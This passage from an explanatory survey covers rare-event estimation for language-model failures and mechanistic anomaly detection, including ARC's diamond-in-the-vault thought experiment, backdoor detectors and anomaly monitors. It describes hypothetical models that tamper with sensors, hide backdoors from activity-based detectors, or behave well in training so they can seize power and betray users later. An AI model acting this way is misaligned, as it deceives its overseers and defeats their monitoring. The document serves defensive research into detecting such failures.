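The last column depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge wrongly flagged their answers less often than that, but estimating a very small probability requires a detector whose errors are rarer than the behaviour being measured.

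To avoid drawing 10,000 answers for every request, the researchers used importance sampling. They steered a copy of the model towards harmful answers by changing its internal activity, collected answers from the copy, and gave each one the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the steered copy.

These weights can vary enormously. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). If the two models' probabilities differ by just 10% at each of 100 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of almost 14,000. A few answers could then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the two models' probabilities and returning to the original model after the opening tokens. An automatic search chooses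 how strongly to steer and when to switch back.

The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, for example, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The direct samples can't confirm anything much rarer than that, so the method's estimates at one in a million depend on the steered copy finding all the main kinds of harmful answer. As with drugs C and D, the estimate could miss a kind that steering doesn't make more common.

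*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without a second model. It starts many answers with the original model and, at intervals, uses signals from the model's internal activity to shift effort towards the partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

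The ideal signal would be the probability that an answer will end in the event, given its beginning. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this probability is the number we are trying to estimate. Trying every continuation isn't feasible either, since even the small model GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. Any practical signal is therefore a partial theory of what leads to the event, and a better theory reduces the computation needed for the estimate.

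### Forecasting from the largest values in a small sample

A developer also needs to know how a system will answer questions that nobody has asked yet. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities of a rare answer in a small set of queries can help predict the highest ones in a much larger set.

For each query, they calculate the probability p that the model shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, under certain conditions and for large n,

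ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b.

They find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores, then extend the line. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by about the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the forecast continues as follows:

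| Number of queries | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 0.002 |
| 100,000 | about 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.065 |

A behaviour that looks negligible in a test of 1,000 queries would then be fairly likely on the worst query in a million. Small risks on many queries can also add up to a large total risk.

The researchers tested forecasts about requests for dangerous chemical and biological information against results from larger sets of queries, up to 1,000 times the size of the original set for some measures. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time,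 while those from a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries were too low 72% of the time.

To make this checking practical, most of the tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers to 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were typically within a factor of about 1.5. The researchers also tried ordinary instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, and predicted how likely the worst instruction was to make the model choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average.

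Extending a line assumes that the worst queries differ from the sampled ones only in degree. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a glitch token that makes the model misbehave every time. The ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary queries would probably not reveal this, and the forecast would be far too low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to capture the extreme behaviour, and they assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a query's probability by several orders of magnitude, so even a small change in how people phrase their questions might make the forecast inaccurate.

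### Probabilities for prompts nobody has written

Estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires a distribution of inputs, and nobody can write one down exactly for natural prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) defines an artificial one. Its system, RARETRAP, draws a short list of random numbers, converts it into a series of points in the token embedding space of a different language model from the one under study, and replaces each point with the nearest token. The model under study only has to answer the resulting prompt, so the method also works on commercial models whose internal activity outsiders can't see.

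RARETRAP then approaches the rare behaviour in stages, much as GA-AMLS does, but it alters the random numbers used to generate the prompts. Suppose the behaviour is an answer of more than 4,000 tokens. RARETRAP might first find the length that a tenth of answers exceed, generate more prompts whose answers exceed it, and repeat. If it takes two stages, and 30 of the 100 answers in the last group are over 4,000 tokens, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003.

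Eshra and colleagues applied this to excessively long answers and pointless repetition in ten open-weight models, and only to long answers in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model showed the behaviour it was tested for, and the estimates took as few as 200 answers. The probabilities varied a good deal between models and between prompt distributions built from different language models.

This procedure does not make the prompts resemble what people type. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as "controlled reference measures", not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. The results can show which of two models is more prone to produce excessively long output when both receive the same strange prompts.

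### What a correct probability leaves out

A failure rate can change greatly when the mix of inputs does, as with the diagnostic system sold to a specialist clinic. Knowing the cause of the failure lets us predict the new rate. In the prescription example, if half of the patients who take drug A at some clinic also take drug B, the rate there is 0.001 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. Someone who knows that the combination causes the failure can calculate this from the clinic's records, but the original figure of one in a million, though accurate, isn't enough to do so.

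We can still limit the failure rate in use if we know how far the distributions differ. If no input is more than K times as common in use as in the distribution studied, the failure rate in use is at most K times the estimate. This gives some support to Wu and Hilton's proposal for models that might behave well only while being tested, which is to choose a distribution that gives at least a small probability to every input the model could meet in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe over all of it. For such a broad distribution, however, K could be astronomically large, so the estimate would have to be accurate at extremely low probabilities. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that random inputs could not cause one by accident.

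An estimated failure rate doesn't identify the cause of the failure. Two models might each fail once in a million inputs, one because of a neglected token and the other because two ordinary features interfere, and they would need different repairs. Importance sampling, unlike activation extrapolation, produces inputs that trigger the failure. An investigator can edit these inputs to find out what about them matters.

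The Alignment Research Center's explanations might not help a human investigator even if its research programme succeeds. The center expects them to be as large as the network and perhaps just as hard for people to read, because they are meant to let an algorithm calculate probabilities. Developers could use those probabilities to train a failure out of the network without anyone learning why it would have happened. For the ten-weight network, the calculation was also an explanation people could understand, but this may not be true of larger networks.

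## Using an account of normal operation to flag the abnormal

An explanation that works only on normal inputs can still be useful if we can tell when it stops working. The Alignment Research Center proposed mechanistic anomaly detection based on this idea. Researchers first explain a model's behavior on trusted data, meaning examples where they are confident nothing is wrong. A program then checks whether the same explanation accounts for each new output, and flags the output if it doesn't. Researchers don't need to know beforehand what a failure looks like or estimate how often one will occur.

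### The diamond in the vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022, explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting at information a model has inferred but doesn't output.) Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to protect the diamond. But the cameras may show a diamond because the real one is still there, or because a thief has tampered with them or left a fake in its place.

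Suppose the owner has many examples in which the diamond stayed in the vault. In these, the model predicts an unchanging picture because it represents a solid object that doesn't move and so reflects the same light from one frame to the next. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture still doesn't change, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If the model predicts this picture by representing the robber and the fake, the explanation from the normal examples no longer accounts for the prediction.

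A detector that looks only for unusual inputs can flag inputs that the model handles normally and miss ordinary inputs that it handles abnormally. ARC gives the example of a language model writing a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may be unable to answer the question correctly, or it may be able to but predict that the character wouldn't know the answer. The text could be the same in both cases, so a detector would have to examine how the model produced it.

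### Checking an explanation on a new input

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* is a paper on ARC's theory of explanation. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which a model acts in a seemingly reasonable way, but through anomalous internal mechanisms. The formal method uses a heuristic estimator, G, a procedure that estimates a quantity from an argument π, which is an explanation in a form that a computer can use. Let L(x) be the model's loss on an input x, which is low when the output looks right. The method then has two steps:

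1. Find an argument π for which G(average of L over the trusted data, given π) is low. The argument then explains why the model does well on this data.
2. For a new input x*, calculate G(L(x*), given π). If the estimate is high, flag the input.

The estimated loss leaves out mechanisms that π doesn't describe. If π describes only how light from an unmoving diamond reaches the cameras, it gives no reason to expect the right picture after a theft, so the estimated loss is high. Measuring L(x*) directly wouldn't reveal the theft, because successful tampering makes the actual loss low, just as normal operation does.

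In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) points out that people don't need to understand the explanation of normal operation. It could be a list of the network's components that are enough to produce the trusted outputs. A program would then flag any output that depended on other components, even if nobody knew what any of them did.

A full explanation of the trusted data might mention tampering, because the model may give it a small probability even there. ARC's proposed solution is to choose a number ε that is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour might then be the complete set of good ones. The program flags a new output if even one of these sets fails to explain it. Suppose the model's predictions on the trusted data have these reasons:

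| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The lock stops a robber | 9.85% |
| A guard dog scares a robber away | 0.1% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.05% |

If ε is 0.2%, a set can leave out both the dog and the tampering, so the program will flag both. If ε is 0.07%, a set can leave out the tampering but not the dog, so the program will flag only the tampering. But the owner can safely choose the smaller ε only if they know tampering is that unlikely. Otherwise, the program can't distinguish a rare good reason from a bad one.

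### Distance from normal activity

Nobody can yet do these calculations for a real language model, so researchers use simpler substitutes. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a model's internal activity is from its usual range. Researchers run the model on trusted inputs and record the activity in one layer as a list of numbers, h. They calculate the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The distance of a new input's activity is

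d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Take a layer with only two neurons, whose activity on trusted inputs has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If a new input moves the first neuron a above its average and the second b above its average, the formula becomes

d = √((a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19).

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
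|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| B | +2 | −2 | 2.8 | 8.9 |

Neither neuron is far outside its usual range on either input, but the two normally rise and fall together, and on input B they don't. If the trusted activity follows a bell curve, a threshold of about 2.45 would flag 5% of normal inputs. Input A would fall below that threshold and input B far above it.

A large distance shows that the activity is unusual, but not that the unusual part affected the output. The detector may flag a harmless change of subject, or miss a small change that completely alters the answer. To better capture what produced the answer, some detectors instead use estimates of how much removing each attention head would change it.

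### Tests on quirky models

To test such detectors, researchers need a model that reaches its answers in two known ways. The research group EleutherAI made "quirky" models by fine-tuning language models on questions about arithmetic, city populations and other subjects. These models learn to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob, though that rule sometimes still gives the right answer. Researchers train the detector only on prompts that mention Alice, then test whether it can pick out those that mention Bob.

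In the first version of this test, a simple detector scored 0.95 on average, where 0.5 is again chance, according to EleutherAI's *mad research update*. But a detector could get a perfect score from the name alone, so Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) gave each character 16 different names in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of Alice's names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with names not used in training.

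These are some of the average scores:

| What the detector uses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the activity | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| How isolated the activity is from similar trusted examples | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| The same measure, applied to the effects of removing attention heads | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of sparse-autoencoder features never active on trusted data | – | 0.737 |
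| A probe trained to tell misconceptions from correct statements | 0.642 | – |
| Activity, with all the unlabelled test prompts available at once | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The last detector did best, but it needs a collection of test prompts, so it is less suited to catching a failure the first time it happens.

Scores varied greatly between tasks. On most of the arithmetic tasks, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.987 for Mistral but only 0.581 for Llama, although both models had learned to answer differently for the two characters. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

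EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* attributes much of this variation to how much the model's average activity differs between the two characters. This difference was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. A model can therefore behave in two clearly different ways while its activity differs too little for these detectors to flag.

Trying more detectors of the same kind doesn't help much. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between scores based on Mahalanobis distance and scores based on counting new sparse-autoencoder features. Detectors based on the effects of removing attention heads were more independent, and sometimes did a little better than chance where the others failed completely. But simple ways of combining the two kinds didn't improve the average score. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the group's more mechanistic methods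 consistently did better than methods based only on activity. The group then made this research a lower priority.

A harmless shift in the data can also cause a detector to make errors. In one set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The best score for Mistral on this set was 0.642, perhaps because the detectors had learned to treat "false" as abnormal.

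Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal outputs, and one output in 10,000 is anomalous. Among a million outputs, it will flag 80 real anomalies and about 50,000 normal outputs, so about one flag in 626 will be correct.

### Newer detectors and planted backdoors

Results from 2026 are better, but they mostly concern backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a trigger, such as a code word. A model with a backdoor has two distinct mechanisms, and researchers know the right answer for each test.

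Influence functions estimate which training examples caused a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) adapted them to measure whether any trusted example "explains" a new output. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the loss on the trusted examples and on the new output. If the same mechanism produces both, the losses should tend to rise and fall together. For example, the losses on two pictures that a model recognises as aeroplanes by their wings will change similarly, but the loss on a picture it classifies as an aeroplane because of a checkerboard pattern in the corner will change differently, so the method flags that picture.

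These are the scores for three backdoors in the small language model Gemma 2 2B:

| What triggers the backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four earlier methods | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code word | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A trigger in a model trained to hide the backdoor from activity-based detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

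The method also outperformed its rivals on image classifiers, but by a smaller margin when the backdoor was rare in training. Keenan and colleagues used a scale on which 1 is a perfect defence and 0.5 means the defence made no difference. When 5% of the training pictures contained the trigger, the best of their versions that check pictures one at a time scored 0.93. When only 0.1% did, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best rival. Part of this drop may be because the model barely learned the backdoor, which would leave a defence less to prevent.

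The method takes more computation than measuring distances, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check outputs already flagged by a detector that needs less computation. It also requires trusted examples on which the model gave the right answer for the right reason. A correct answer isn't enough to establish this, because it can be reached for the wrong reason, as Bob's sometimes are.

Another approach represents normal operation with a second model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activity on harmless prompts. These prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour, so the reference model doesn't learn to imitate it. A large difference between the two models' activity on a new prompt suggests that the suspect model is doing something the reference model never learned.

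Detectors that learn only from normal data have a disadvantage, but it may be modest. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an average of 9.4% of attacks succeeded against such a detector, compared with 5.6% against the best detector trained on examples of other attacks. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compared several methods on six language models and found that the best method depended on the model. On the smallest model, no method that worked without labelled examples reached a score of 0.80.

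A detector that catches backdoors may not catch natural failures, because a backdoor has its own mechanism by design. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Karpathy, for example, came from its usual mechanism for answering questions, so a detector that checked only whether that mechanism was active might have missed the error.

### When an unusual reason is harmless

Sometimes the owner of the vault wants the model to do something new. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted examples, and the model later stops a robber with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for an unusual reason, so the method may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. ARC considers this a more serious problem than occasional false alarms about rare but familiar reasons.

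In some uses, false alarms might be acceptable because people can review each unusual case. ARC also suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there, whether nobody came or the AI stopped a robber. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the normal readings don't depend on the diamond being there. A program could therefore look for the latest event that both readings normally depend on, and accept any new way of bringing that event about. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses several measurements in each test task, partly because they can provide stronger evidence of tampering.

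A former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can correctly separate normal from abnormal operation, and expects false alarms even when a robber uses a slightly different kind of drill. Others at ARC expect false alarms only in much stranger situations. Neither side can show that it is right, because there is no working algorithm to test.

ARC has also considered using the fact that incomplete tampering leaves contradictory evidence. If we removed half of an honest AI's actions, a thief might succeed, but all the cameras would show the same empty vault. If we removed half of a dishonest AI's tampering, one camera might show the diamond and another an empty stand. The same critic points out that an AI could hire people to do the tampering, and removing part of that plan might not produce a contradiction. An honest AI could also look guilty if a robber tries to tamper with every camera and the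 AI protects them all, because removing half of its actions would leave half the cameras showing false pictures.

### When the normal explanation also covers the bad case

Suppose a model behaves well in training only because this will help it gain power later, and then turns on its users when it has the chance. "The model does whatever will gain it the most power" explains both its good behaviour and its betrayal, so a detector that used this explanation would flag neither.

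ARC responds that the explanation should be more specific. During training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. An explanation based on those beliefs and that fixed decision wouldn't account for answers that change because the decision has changed. The former ARC researcher isn't convinced that any level of detail would catch the betrayal without also flagging many harmless new situations. The model might also have done small harmful things in the trusted data without anyone noticing, which would make the betrayal less of a departure from normal.

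It is also unclear which facts an explanation can leave unexplained. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the names appear together in its training text. Nothing inside the network explains why a man had that name, so an explanation has to include it as a fact about the data. But if an explanation also leaves "the model behaves well when asked to" unexplained, it can't help us predict when the model will stop. One reply is that training already has to determine which facts a network memorises and which it derives from more general rules, so a search for explanations could follow the same division. The critic answers that training only has to make the model perform well, whereas the search would also have to reveal scheming that doesn't affect performance.

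In 2022, ARC said it didn't yet have an adequate notion of explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by one of its researchers, says nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or given serious evidence for it. The post calls the work an optional part of ARC's plan and "mostly on the back burner", though many of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic.

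### Flags that come with a reason

In an older approach, people write down what counts as reasonable, so no general theory of explanation is needed. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) describes a system for self-driving cars in which each part has its own monitor. The monitor checks the part's output against hand-written rules about common sense and safe driving, then gives a judgement with a reason. When the reasons conflict, a program called a synthesiser determines which part to trust, using a list of priorities with passenger safety at the top.

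Gilpin tested this on a simulation of an accident in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The car's software had classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. In the simulation, the monitors gave these judgements:

- **Vision:** unreasonable, because one object can't be all three things.
- **LiDAR** (a sensor that measures distances with laser light): reasonable, because it had detected a large moving object that the car should avoid.
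- **Driving:** reasonable, because the car had been moving quickly in a straight line.

The synthesiser recommended slowing down and veering, since the car was going too fast to stop suddenly. Its explanation was that the vision output was inconsistent but the LiDAR had provided strong evidence of something to avoid. The example shows how the design works more than how well it would perform on the road, because Gilpin set the changing labels by hand and adjusted the LiDAR data to include the bicycle.

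For a larger test, Gilpin took real driving data and randomly changed the labels or sizes of half of the objects in each scene. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every error that a monitor finds | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always trust one chosen part | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Synthesiser with the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

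A stated reason makes a flag easier to check. An engineer who reads that the vision labels were inconsistent can look at the labels, whereas a Mahalanobis distance of 8.9 doesn't indicate where to look. But the rules cover only problems that someone thought to write down, and they need inputs with clear names, such as "vehicle" or "moving".

Even Gilpin's reason identifies only the part that departed from normal operation and the rule it broke. To find out why the vision network kept changing its answer, an engineer would still have to examine the network or vary the scene. Keenan and colleagues also see detection as a first step, after which researchers would use interpretability methods to study the flagged cases.
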